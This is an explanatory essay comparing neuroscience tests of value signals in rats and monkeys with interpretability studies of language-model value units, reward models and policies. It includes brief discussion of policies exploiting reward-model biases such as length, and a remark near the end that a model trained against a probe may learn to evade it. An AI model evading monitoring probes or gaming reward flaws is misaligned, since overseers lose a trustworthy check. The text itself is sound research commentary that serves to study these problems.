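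Silencing the region has given conflicting results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, trained six rats to choose between food pellets of different flavours and amounts. Their laboratory had already silenced the outer (lateral) part of the region without affecting such choices, so this time they used light to silence the inner (medial) part. The average exchange rate was 1.65 pellets to one with or without the light. The margin of error was about 10 per cent, so they would probably have noticed a larger shift in the rate. The light didn't make the choices more variable either. It did disrupt the same rats in another task, in which each reward takes more work than the last, so the silencing was effective.

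Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found the opposite in 12 rats that chose between blackcurrant-flavoured and lemon-flavoured water. When the researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, the rats chose the larger drink less reliably, and their preferences between flavours no longer resembled their usual ones. When the rats saw one cue at a time and had no choice to make, they still responded faster to cues for larger drinks, so they could see the cues and remember what they meant.

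Gardner and colleagues suggest that the brain has more than one circuit for making such choices, which could reconcile these findings. Suppose two areas each estimate how much better apple is than grape, both arrive at 1, and the monkey acts on the average of the available estimates. If electrical current pushes one estimate to −3, the average becomes −1 and the monkey switches to grape. Silencing that area instead leaves only the other estimate of 1, so the monkey still chooses apple. In this example, the monkey normally uses the area's signal but can choose without it.

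Redundancy can explain why silencing worked in one group of rats and not another only if one task left the rats with a backup that the other didn't. The experiments differed in several ways. Gardner and colleagues used six flavours and showed the number of pellets by the number of segments in a symbol. Gore and colleagues used two flavours and showed the amount of drink by the size of a moving pattern. Gore and colleagues also silenced a different part of the region from the one silenced in Gardner and colleagues' 2018 experiment.

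Overtraining may also contribute to the difference, but it probably doesn't explain it alone. Gardner and colleagues retrained their rats for about five weeks after surgery and then tested them for about eight. By then, choosing may have become routine. That would fit the evidence that rats need this region to work out a new value but not to act on an old one. But Gore and colleagues also trained their rats to a set standard before silencing anything, and some of these rats had the same flavour preferences four months apart.

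Gardner and colleagues' null result is a good one because they had a margin of error and checked that the silencing worked. It shows that these rats could make well-practised choices almost normally without the medial part of the region, but not that an intact rat ignores the signal there. It is even weaker evidence about rats facing unfamiliar choices.

### Value and dopamine units in a language model

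In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for counterparts of value cells and dopamine cells in language models, then removed some of them. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value of a partial solution is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

To find this quantity, Xu and colleagues trained a probe, a small network with one hidden layer, on the activations of one layer at a time. They used temporal-difference learning, which minimizes the sum of the probe's squared prediction errors. The only reward comes at the end and the discount factor γ is very close to 1, so until then each error is about the change from one estimate to the next. If the probe gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 over a short solution that turns out to be correct and earns a reward of 1, the errors are about 0.1, 0.3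 and 0.1. They chose this method because a probe trained only on the final result could rely on fixed features of the question.

Xu and colleagues tested the probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They ranked the layer's units by the total size of the probe's weights on each one and discarded the lowest. The probe predicted success about as well with 1 per cent of the units as with all of them. In a model with 3,584 units per layer, that is about 36, which they call value neurons.

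The predictions were only moderately accurate. Xu and colleagues measure accuracy as the chance that a question the model will get right scores higher than one it will get wrong, so guessing at random would give 50 per cent. Across four models and two sets of questions, the value units averaged 67 per cent, against 62 per cent for question length alone. On the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length did better than the value units on both sets. At the end of a finished answer, the value units mostly scored above 80 per cent.

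The search for dopamine units was similar, but Xu and colleagues calculated the prediction errors directly. They split each solution into paragraphs, had the model finish the solution many times from the end of each one, and counted how often it succeeded. If 40 per cent of attempts succeed when they start just before a paragraph and 90 per cent succeed when they start just after it, the paragraph has an error of +0.5. They trained a second probe to predict these errors, using only paragraphs with errors above 0.3 or below −0.3. Again, a small fraction of the units was enough to make the predictions.

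One of these units, number 1,517 in layer 5, peaked in their examples when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. But across all layers of one model, the probes' predictions had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the actual errors. Even so, when three models each wrote four versions of every paragraph and kept the one the probe scored highest, they solved 72.3 per cent of competition maths problems on average, compared with 66.1 per cent when a version was picked at random and 67.3 per cent with the best rival method.

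Xu and colleagues then set the top 1 per cent of value units to zero, one layer at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems. The intact model solved 75.2 per cent of the competition problems.

| Layer changed | Accuracy without value units | Accuracy without random units | Accuracy without units chosen by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
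| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

When Xu and colleagues removed the value units in layer 2, accuracy fell from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent on school maths and from 82.2 to 66.2 per cent on science questions. On two tests of factual recall, it rose from 42.6 to 46.2 per cent on one and fell from 27.2 to 24.2 per cent on the other. They also trained a probe to predict the next token, and removing the units that mattered most to that probe had no effect.

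These results show that the units matter a great deal for solving problems. They don't show that the model values anything in the everyday sense, because "value" here means the chance of a correct answer. A model could choose a task with a low chance of success over one with a high chance. Confidence would be a better name for this quantity. Training also rewarded this model for correct answers, so its confidence and expected reward coincide. But about 44 per cent of the top value units were the same in the original Qwen model, before any reinforcement learning, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance. That suggests the units are mainly connected to the difficulty of the problem, not to the reward.

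It is also unclear why losing an estimate of success should ruin a model's maths. A person who lost all sense of how well she was doing might give up too early or miss mistakes, but she could still add. She would not go from solving three problems in four to solving one in 80, as the model did without the value units in layer 5. A drop that large looks more like general damage.

The intact factual recall is weaker evidence against general damage than it seems. Xu and colleagues tested recall only with the units in layer 2 removed, where the damage to maths was smallest. Factual answers are also shorter than solutions to maths problems, so small faults have less chance to accumulate. Suppose the damage has a one in 1,000 chance of ruining an answer at each token. A five-token answer would be unaffected 99.5 per cent of the time, but a 700-token answer only about half the time. That would be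 enough to cut accuracy from 75 to 37 per cent without any special link to value. Testing the damaged model on short sums and long factual essays would distinguish between the two explanations.

Xu and colleagues call the causal evidence preliminary. They warn that a probe trained on different solutions might select different units, and that the value units may overlap with units whose activations are unusually large. When they removed several kinds of unit known for extreme activations, the largest drop on competition maths was 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value units in the same layer. This helps address the concern about overlap, but none of these controls matches the value units one for one in typical activation size. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent replication, planned in advance, but don't give its results.

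A better test would ask the model to act on its confidence. Suppose it can answer a question and earn 1 point if it is right, or skip it and earn 0.5. If the model uses its estimate of success, it should answer whenever the estimate is above 0.5. Raising the value units enough to move the estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 should make it answer a question it would have skipped. Moving the estimate from 0.7 to 0.9 should not change its choice unless the reward for skipping rises to 0.8. Its accuracy on answered questions of equal difficulty should stay about the same. Xu and colleagues name steering as a natural next step.

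A model that has to learn from rewards as it goes would be a closer parallel to the animal experiments. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for prediction errors in Llama 3 70B during tasks of this kind, with the rewards given in the prompt.

### How interventions mislead

Setting a unit to zero removes its information, but it can also put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Most units hover around zero, so zeroing them changes little. But if a unit normally varies between 29 and 31, the rest of the network has adapted to a number near 30, and setting the unit to zero is a large disturbance. Replacing the activation with its average, 30, removes the information without that disturbance.

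Choosing between zeroing a component and setting it to its average can reverse a conclusion. In *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a LessWrong post, a researcher working in their spare time looked for the part of a small Gemma model that drives one sparse-autoencoder feature. Zeroing one component cut the feature's activity by 57 per cent, while setting it to its average raised the activity by 7 per cent. This is one feature in one layer, but Xu and colleagues' experiment could have the same problem, and it would be easy to repeat with averages.

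Random units are also a weak comparison if the chosen units are much more active. Fujisawa and Kondo used a stricter comparison in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*. They compared a small Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on maths, and looked for features specific to one version. Repeating the search from different random starting points found these features again, so they were probably not due to chance. But removing them had no detectably greater effect on the task than removing random features of similar magnitude.

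Steering experiments need random comparisons too. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) damaged one layer of a model, which impaired its spatial reasoning, and then added a chosen direction back at the next layer. Accuracy recovered by 8.0 points, but 22 random directions of the same size recovered 6.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8. The paper accepts that the chosen direction was one of many that would have worked. The preference vector in Gemma did much better on this test, since random directions had no effect on the model's choices.

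The strength of an intervention can change what it tests. In a part of the monkey brain that responds to motion, a weak current makes the monkey more likely to report motion in one direction. A stronger current spreads to neighbouring cells that prefer the opposite direction, and the monkey's reports become more random. Something similar can happen in neural networks. According to the forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a single unit in a language model slightly favoured specific names over generic words while its activation stayed within a narrow band, but large increases or decreases sharply reduced that preference. Researchers should therefore try a range of strengths and check that the effect grows smoothly, starting from the smallest strength.

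A subtler problem is that a direction can affect behavior through a pathway that is normally dormant. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this in 2023 for patching, in which a researcher copies part of the activations from one run of a network into another. Suppose a network has two units. The first is 1 for a preferred task and −1 for a dispreferred one, but no later part of the network uses it. Later parts do use the second unit, but it is always 0, so neither unit affects the network's choices.

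Now suppose a researcher patches the direction halfway between the two units. The activations are (1, 0) for a liked task and (−1, 0) for a disliked one, so a probe along this direction separates them perfectly. Copying the liked task's reading into the disliked run means adding (1, 1), which gives (0, 1). The second unit is now 1, a value it never normally takes, and later parts of the network respond. The direction therefore predicts the preference, and patching it changes the choice, even though the network doesn't normally use it. The researcher can catch the mistake by patching each unit separately. Neither patch changes the choice, because later parts of the network don't use the first unit and the second is 0 in both runs.

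Steering can also fail on a signal that is easy to read. *Detection Is Not Enough*, a small replication project on Gemma 3 4B, found that strong signals often made poor targets for steering. Similarly, the probe that predicted Qwen's preferences well did little to control its choices. Such a failure might mean that the model doesn't use the signal, or only that the best direction for reading it isn't the best one for changing it.

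### Grades of causal evidence

The same standard can apply to brains and networks. Going down the table, each grade supports a stronger claim that the system uses the signal.

| Grade | What the researcher shows | What could still mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The signal predicts value in new cases better than control signals do | Something that accompanies value |
| Disruption | Removing the signal harms choices more than removing a matched part does, and spares other abilities | General damage |
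| Direction | Raising the signal for an option makes the system choose it more, and random changes of the same size do not | A dormant pathway, or greater attention to the option |
| Amount | Choices shift by as much as the change in the signal implies, while the signal stays in its normal range | A wrong assumption about the signal's scale |
| Route | Blocking the connection between the signal and the parts that act on it removes its effect | Other signals that use the same connection |

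A signal can reach a higher grade without reaching disruption, because a system with backups can use a signal and still work without it. Gemma's preference vector reaches direction, although removing it left nearly all of Gemma's choices unchanged. The dopamine signal in Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' mice reaches only prediction for the next choice. Xu and colleagues' value units fall between prediction and disruption until someone rules out general damage as the explanation.

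The 2020 stimulation study in monkeys comes closest to testing amount, because the expected bias depended on the range of each juice. Gore and colleagues found that when rats chose the larger drink, signals about the coming choice appeared in the orbitofrontal cortex before they appeared in the striatum. When the researchers silenced only the connection between the two regions, the rats chose the larger drink less reliably but kept their flavour preferences. The connection therefore seems to carry information the rats need to compare amounts, while flavour preferences seem to influence choice through another pathway.

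Testing the amount should be easier in a network. Suppose a researcher has fitted utilities to a model's choices with the formula used for apples and oranges, and has a probe that reads them from the activations. She steers the activations for one task until the probe's reading rises by 1. If the model was indifferent between that task and another, it should now choose the steered task 73 per cent of the time. If it used to choose that task 27 per cent of the time, it should now be indifferent. Getting the model from indifference to choosing the task 99 per cent of the time should take a rise of about 4.6. If a rise of 1 has that effect, the steering is probably doing something besides raising the task's utility.

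## What changes when the subject is a learned reward model

A researcher who wants to steer a policy's preferences and check the size of the effect first has to find a signal that stands for value. A reward model doesn't require that search, because its output is the score. Training also gives the gap between two scores a fixed meaning, since the gap determines the predicted chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Neuroscientists who study monkeys have no value signal with these properties.

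She doesn't know which features of an answer the score depends on, or whether they are the ones the reward model's makers intended, such as thoroughness rather than length.

Some of the earlier difficulties disappear. It is hard to tell shaped versions of a reward function apart by observing behaviour, but a researcher can look up a reward model's score for any answer. The puzzle of the perverse monkey, which picks whatever it likes least, doesn't arise either, because developers train the policy towards high scores. One ambiguity remains because training only compares answers to the same question. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one question wouldn't affect training, so if a cookery answer scores 3 and a legal answer scores 2, the cookery answer isn't necessarily better.

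### How the score is built

Developers usually make a reward model from a language model. They remove the final part, which turns activations into predictions of the next token, and replace it with a reward head, a list of weights with one weight for each unit. The score is

r = w_r · h + b_r

where h is the activations at the last token of the answer, w_r is the list of weights and b_r is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.

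The activations h are themselves a sum. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a part called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total that passes through the network. Apart from a rescaling step at the end, the score therefore splits exactly into one contribution from each part:

r = w_r · h₀ + Σ (w_r · a_l + w_r · m_l) + b_r

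Here h₀ is the total before the first layer, and a_l and m_l are what the attention part and the MLP of layer l add to it. If the weights w_r are (2, −1), a layer that adds (0.5, 0.2) contributes 0.8 to the score, and a layer that adds (1, 1) contributes 1. Likewise, a sparse autoencoder feature with activation f and direction d contributes f × (w_r · d).

In a reward model, w_r is the combination the model uses, at least at the last step. This solves the problem with the monkey and the lamp, where a researcher could decode either monkey's values but couldn't tell which combination the network used.

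Not every reward model has such a head. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, describes generative reward models, which write their judgement out in words, and training methods that use fixed rules or skip the separate reward model altogether. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, study the implicit kind, in which the score is how much more likely a language model has become to write the answer than it was before training:

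r = β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, π_ref is the same probability for the original model, and β sets the scale. This score depends on every token of the answer, and there is no direction w_r along which to read it.

### Two reward models that agree on every test

Suppose two reward models have the same activations, with one unit for correctness (1 or 0) and one for length in hundreds of words. Model A's weights are 2 for correctness and 0 for length, and Model B's are 0 for correctness and 1 for length. In every test pair, the correct answer happens to be 200 words longer than the wrong one.

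| Answer | Correct | Words | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pair, first answer | Yes | 300 | 2 | 3 |
| Test pair, second answer | No | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| New pair, first answer | Yes | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| New pair, second answer | No | 300 | 0 | 3 |

On the test pairs, both models have a gap of 2 and predict an 88 per cent chance that people will choose the correct answer. A thousand more pairs of this kind would not distinguish them. On the new pair, Model A still predicts 88 per cent for the correct answer, while Model B predicts 12 per cent.

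Splitting the scores into each unit's contribution could have told the models apart without the new pair, since the whole gap comes from the correctness unit in Model A and the length unit in Model B. A probe would not have helped, because correctness is just as easy to decode from Model B's activations as from Model A's, although Model B's score ignores it. In a real network, though, the units have no labels and most respond to several things at once.

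Razin and colleagues produced something close to this pair of models. They took questions that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and wrote four answers that agree and four that disagree. They then trained two kinds of reward model, one with a reward head and one implicit, to score agreement higher. Both kinds started from the same language model and used the same data and training objective. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrased answers, the models with a reward head were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2 per cent of the time.

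That is far worse than guessing, and the formula above suggests why. An implicit model can raise the score of "I agree" only by making those exact words more likely, which takes probability away from other possible wordings. A reward head scores activations, which tend to be similar for sentences with similar meanings. If the activations are (1, 0) for the approved answer, (0, 1) for the rejected one and (0.9, 0.1) for a paraphrase of the approved one, training the head raises the paraphrase's score too.

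The difference was smaller with real preference data. Reward heads lost less accuracy than the implicit models on paraphrased and translated answers, but the implicit models did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code.

### Early attempts to explain learned rewards

Researchers encountered this problem before language models were the main subject. Michaud, Gleave and Russell believed their 2020 paper, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, was the first to apply interpretability methods for neural networks to a reward function. In one experiment, an agent moved around a small grid and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block, which could be in either of two corners. The researchers trained a network to reproduce this reward from pictures of the grid before and after each move.

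The true reward depended on where the goal had been before the move and whether the agent now covered it. But Michaud and colleagues measured how sensitive the network's output was to each pixel and found that it depended almost entirely on the picture after the move. They guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if that picture showed a goal block and 1 if it didn't. The two rules agree on ordinary moves, because an agent that reaches the goal hides it. To test the guess, they made pictures that would never occur in the game. With no goal anywhere, the network gave a reward close to 1. With two goals, one of which the agent had just reached, it gave about 0.

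Another surprise came from the Atari game Seaquest, where the learned reward depended mostly on the part of the screen that displays the score. In Breakout, it depended on the position of the ball. Breakout's score display updates one step too late to be useful, so that network had to learn something about the game itself.

In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) converted a learned reward function into a simpler equivalent one before plotting it, which often made it much easier to understand. Others built reward functions that people could read from the start, such as decision trees, but *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) warns that such functions can perform worse.

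### Contributions and causes

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library that splits a reward model's score in the way described above, and tries it on two open 32-layer models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. ArmoRM has 19 separate objectives, and the library averages their weights into a single w_r.

One of the library's tools applies the head to the running total partway through the network, to find where the preference forms. In Skywork, the score gap between the better and the worse answer reached half its final size about 90 per cent of the way through. In ArmoRM this happened earlier, between 64 and 78 per cent of the way through on average, and varied much more from pair to pair. The preference may form earlier than these figures suggest, since earlier layers could hold it along a direction that the head doesn't use.

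The score seemed to come from the end of the network when it was split by contribution. The last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of every 200 pairs, in both models and on each of helpfulness, safety and correctness.

Nadaf then replaced each part's activations on one answer with its activations on the other answer in the pair, and measured how much the score changed. If a part's contribution showed how much it affects the score, ranking the 64 parts by contribution should have given a similar order to ranking them by the effect of the swap. The average rank correlation was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, and it was not reliably positive in any of the six comparisons. For one Skywork pair, the last MLP had the largest contribution, 5.6, but swapping its activations had almost no effect. The largest effect, 30.3, came from the MLP in the first layer.

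Nadaf's explanation is that the network is redundant, so other parts can make up for the loss of a late layer but not an early one. Redundancy can't fully explain the result for the last MLP, because only the rescaling and the head come after it. Swapping its activations should change the score by roughly the difference between what it contributes to the two answers. If it adds 5.6 to both, its contribution is large but has no effect on the preference. The swap may also have missed the last token, the only one that reaches the head, because the two answers had different lengths.

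The effect in the first layer looks too large. The average helpfulness gap between the better and worse answers was 6.4, so a swap that carried over only what made one answer better should not move the score by 30. The first layers prepare the words for the rest of the network, and inserting one answer's words into the middle of another probably scrambles the text. The large effect may therefore just be damage, as with the other interventions discussed earlier. Nadaf's library has a tool that would be good for checking this, because it flags swapped activations that are far from normal ones.

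The result also rests on one pair for each of the three qualities in each model, as Nadaf acknowledges. I take it as a warning against treating a contribution as a cause, not as a measurement of how often the two differ.

Another of Nadaf's experiments is weaker causal evidence than it appears. Nadaf found directions in the activations for six concepts, including agreement, confidence and hedging, and added each one to the network in varying amounts. Skywork's score rose linearly each time, with a slope between 2.8 and 3.0 times the direction's alignment with w_r. Simple multiplication would produce this pattern if the direction reached the head more or less unchanged, so the experiment adds little to the alignment figures. The directions also may not isolate the concepts they are named for. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet adding either one raised the score. When Nadaf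 compared Skywork's scores for more and less confident versions of the same text, the more confident version scored lower, although there were only two such pairs.

### Scores made of named features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, designed a reward model whose score is easy to split up. They call it SARM. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations halfway through a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence, and threw away the second half of the network. They then put a reward head directly on the features, so the score is

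r = Σ z_i w_i

where z_i is the activation of feature i and w_i is its weight. They froze the autoencoder and trained the remaining layers and the head on 80,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o then read the passages that activated each feature and described what they had in common.

The features' descriptions are more reassuring than their example passages. As a developer would hope, the features described as covering calculations and programming, and ethical considerations, have positive weights. Those for offensive language and harmful advice have negative weights. But two of the example passages for the calculation feature end with a final answer in a box, so the feature might reward the look of a finished solution whether or not the sum is right. One of the passages for the ethics feature is just a polite offer to answer further questions.

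Zhang and colleagues also picked the feature most associated with safety and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for the good answers to safety questions, and all other scores hardly changed. Because the score is a weighted sum, only answers that activate the feature could have changed, so the experiment tests where the feature is active. It's a reasonable test, but it groups the bad answers to safety questions with all the answers on other subjects. If the bad safety answers had gained as much as the good ones, the change could have been hard to see.

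Using readable features didn't obviously hurt performance. The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, against 71.8 for a conventional model nearly twice its size and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2. Replacing the autoencoder with an untrained layer of the same size reduced the largest model's score to 68.4, so the features do help. A conventional reward head on the same half of the network would have been a more direct comparison.

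Instead of designing a new reward model, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained a sparse autoencoder on ordinary ones. The reward models were small Llama models trained on about 102,000 pairs of answers that mostly concerned safety. For each feature, the researchers compared its total activation on the answers people chose with its total on the answers they rejected:

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

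The constant C stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. For example, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 gets a score s of 0.4 when C is 100. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest scores for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that received the top rating.

The highest-ranked feature, with a score of 0.59, shows that a label can mislead. GPT-4o described it as capturing text that engages in or promotes harmful or discriminatory material, but its positive score means it is more active in the answers people chose. This may be because good refusals tend to name the harm they refuse to help with.

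Shi and colleagues tested the features by changing the training data. They used the 32 features to find the pairs that most strongly favour safe answers, swapped the labels on those pairs so that the unsafe answer counted as the preferred one, and trained new reward models. These are the results for the smaller model when they swapped the labels on 5 per cent of pairs:

| How they chose the pairs | Safety score | Chat score |
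|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Largest gap in the reward model's scores | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Strongest on the safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The features clearly pick out the pairs that teach a reward model about safety and little else. Researchers couldn't run this experiment on an animal, because they can't repeat its upbringing with one lesson reversed. The experiment doesn't show that the original reward model's score depends on these 32 features, because a good text classifier might have found the same pairs. To test that, the researchers would have to remove the features from the reward model and see whether its scores for unsafe answers rise.

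Using the features to clean the data had a smaller effect. Removing the lowest-ranked 4 per cent of pairs raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2, while randomly removing between 4 and 10 per cent gave scores from 91.2 to 93.0.

### Features that accompany what people prefer

In preference data, the better answers tend to be longer, tidier and more confident, much as monkeys are more attentive when they expect more juice. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-reward pieces of reasoning with 1,000 low-reward ones. The high-reward ones were also longer, so a feature that separates the two groups may track only length or whether the solution was complete.

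As in neuroscience, the remedy is to vary one thing and hold the rest fixed. This is much easier with a reward model, which can score any text any number of times. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses rewrites that only lengthen or shorten an answer to identify the direction in the activations that represents length. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a language model propose reasons why one answer scored higher than another, limited to features that a small edit could add or remove.

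In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated 500 answers with Markdown formatting (headings, bold text and bullet points) and made a copy of each with the formatting removed and the words unchanged. They identified sparse-autoencoder features that were consistently more active on the formatted versions and set the ten strongest to zero. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy on the hardest part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can ignore style, by an average of 7.3 points, and overall performance held up. Suppressing the difference between the two versions directly in the raw activations badly damaged the models.

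Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3. Nadaf's analysis of contributions along w_r pointed to the last layers instead, but both findings can be right, since late layers may use what early layers detected to set the score. Someone who looked only at those contributions would therefore have searched for the formatting bias in the wrong layers.

Sun and colleagues' autoencoders were trained on the original Llama model's activations, and they reproduced the reward models' activations well only in the first ten layers. Even in those layers, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction changed the reward score by about 0.7 to 1.1 with no features removed. The method would probably miss a bias that forms in later layers.

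Changes that people ought to ignore can also reverse a reward model's ranking. In an example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a reward model correctly scored 2 August 1776 above 4 July as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed. The ranking flipped when the researchers added a warning to the correct answer that it might be harmful or misleading, and a note to the wrong answer that it was helpful and safe. They attribute such flips to features that predict preferences in the training data but are easily disrupted.

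Their examples show that flips exist but are weaker evidence of how common they are, because one of their methods keeps rewording both answers until the ranking changes. Adding the warning may also change an answer's meaning, since a person might reasonably trust an answer less if it ends with a statement that it could be misleading.

Looking inside a reward model can show that its score depends on answer length, but not whether it should. If the judges preferred longer answers, a reward model that scores length has learned their preferences accurately, and the developers' disagreement is with the judges. Developers who audit a reward model therefore have to decide which of the judges' choices were mistakes, just as researchers who infer rewards from behaviour have to make assumptions about which choices are mistakes.

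### Why a sound reward model does not guarantee a sound policy

Suppose an audit correctly shows developers that they have Model A, whose score depends only on correctness. They use it to train a policy. On the training questions, the policy's long answers are correct 80 per cent of the time and its short ones 40 per cent, so long answers earn 1.6 on average and short ones 0.8. If the policy writes both equally often, the baseline is 1.2, so training makes long answers more likely and short ones less likely. The policy may learn to write long answers even though the reward model gives length no weight.

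A flawed reward model can also produce a good policy. Michaud and colleagues put the network that had learned the wrong rule about goal blocks into a grid with two goals. Its rewards were badly wrong, at about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 otherwise, but reaching a goal still earned the highest reward. Policies trained on this reward did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true one. The researchers point out that this would change if the grid contained an object that deleted every goal block, because the learned reward would send the agent straight to it and the true reward would be 0. Methods that explain a reward function's output can't show by themselves which of its errors will affect a policy.

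An audit also covers only the answers someone thought to test, but training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including answers unlike any in the test set.

Michaud and colleagues give a good reason to audit reward models anyway. When a trained policy misbehaves, its behaviour alone often can't show whether the reward function was wrong or the training failed to follow it. Checking the reward model separately helps distinguish the two. Nadaf proposes testing the link between reward model and policy by removing an unwanted concept from the reward head, training a policy on the edited model and seeing whether the policy changes. For Model B, that would mean setting the weight on length to zero, retraining the policy and counting the words in its answers.

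## What differs when the subject is a trained AI policy

A reward model outputs a score, but a policy outputs only probabilities for the next token. A researcher studying a policy therefore has to find a value signal before comparing it with anything, as a neuroscientist does with a brain. This search is easier in a policy than in a brain in some ways and harder in others.

| | Animal | Trained policy | Effect on the test |
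|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | A sample of cells, with noise | Every activation, exactly | Easier |
| Repeating a trial | The animal has changed since the last one | The rerun is identical | Easier |
| Learning history | Mostly unknown | Developers have the training data and earlier versions | Easier |
| The right answer | Unknown | Researchers can plant a goal | Easier, if planted goals resemble natural ones |
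| Reward signal | Dopamine cells respond while the animal behaves | No known counterpart | Harder |
| Reasons to expect a value system | Evolution and shared anatomy | Neither | Harder |
| The chooser | One animal with fairly stable tastes | Many possible characters | Harder |

### What a network makes easier

Researchers can record and manipulate an artificial neural network more completely than any nervous system, even a worm's. Lindsay (2022) points out in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that researchers who still can't explain the network have to look for the fault in their analysis, because they can't blame input from an unrecorded region as a neuroscientist can.

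Researchers can also rerun a policy's choice with one activation changed and everything else the same. If the policy then picks a different task, the change caused it. Researchers can't repeat a trial this exactly with a monkey, because it will always have learned or drunk something since the last one.

Developers have the policy's training data. They usually also have a copy of the network from before each stage of training, which neuroscientists don't have for an animal's brain. Developers also know which reward function they used, but this is of limited help in identifying what the policy wants because, as Turner argued, reward can strengthen useful habits without making the policy want reward.

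### What a policy may lack

Neuroscientists who study reward know roughly where to record, because rats, monkeys and people all have dopamine cells in the midbrain. Nobody has found anything in a trained policy that broadcasts an error to the rest of the system as it runs, as those cells do. Reward affects the network only by changing its weights during training, and those changes normally stop once the policy is in use. The units that Xu and colleagues likened to dopamine cells track changes in the chance of success, but there is no evidence that the network learns from them.

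A researcher studying a policy therefore has no ready-made linking hypothesis like the one for dopamine and has to search thousands of units or directions, which makes false matches more likely. A prediction error might still appear when a model learns from rewards listed in its prompt, and Demircan and colleagues looked for one there.

There is an evolutionary reason to expect animals to have some kind of value system. They have to learn during their lives which foods and places are good, and nothing outside them adjusts their synapses, so they need an internal signal of how well things are going. Mineault and colleagues discuss proposals to infer the brain's reward functions partly by comparing species. A trained policy can do without an internal signal of this kind because the developers' software adjusts its weights.

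Finding a signal in one network is also little help in locating it in another. The preference vector that controlled Gemma's choices had little effect in Qwen. A policy's preferences can change with the character it plays, as Gilg and colleagues found with Gemma's evil persona, so a researcher has to specify whose preferences she is testing.

Ordinary training can change how easily probes can read a model's preferences without changing its behaviour much. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six common methods of training on human preferences to three small models, then trained probes to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. On Llama, DPO, which adjusts the policy directly on pairs of answers, made the two harder to separate, while another method, KTO, made them easier to separate. Llama's average score for chat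 quality was 6.33 out of 10 before training, 6.45 after DPO and 6.31 after KTO. A drop in a probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model's behaviour has changed. If developers train a model until a probe stops finding anything wrong, the model may learn to evade the probe, which would then no longer be a useful check.

### Neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists can't plant a goal in a monkey, but some have tried their methods on artificial systems that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and Commodore 64, which has 3,510 transistors and which engineers understand at every level. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and studied the chip as they would an animal's brain.

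"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing a simulated chip's transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining few hundred stopped only one or two games. Those transistors perform simple operations, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors.

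A few transistors switched on at a rate that closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, much as some cells' firing follows the value of juice. Jonas and Kording show five such transistors, and none is directly involved in setting that brightness.

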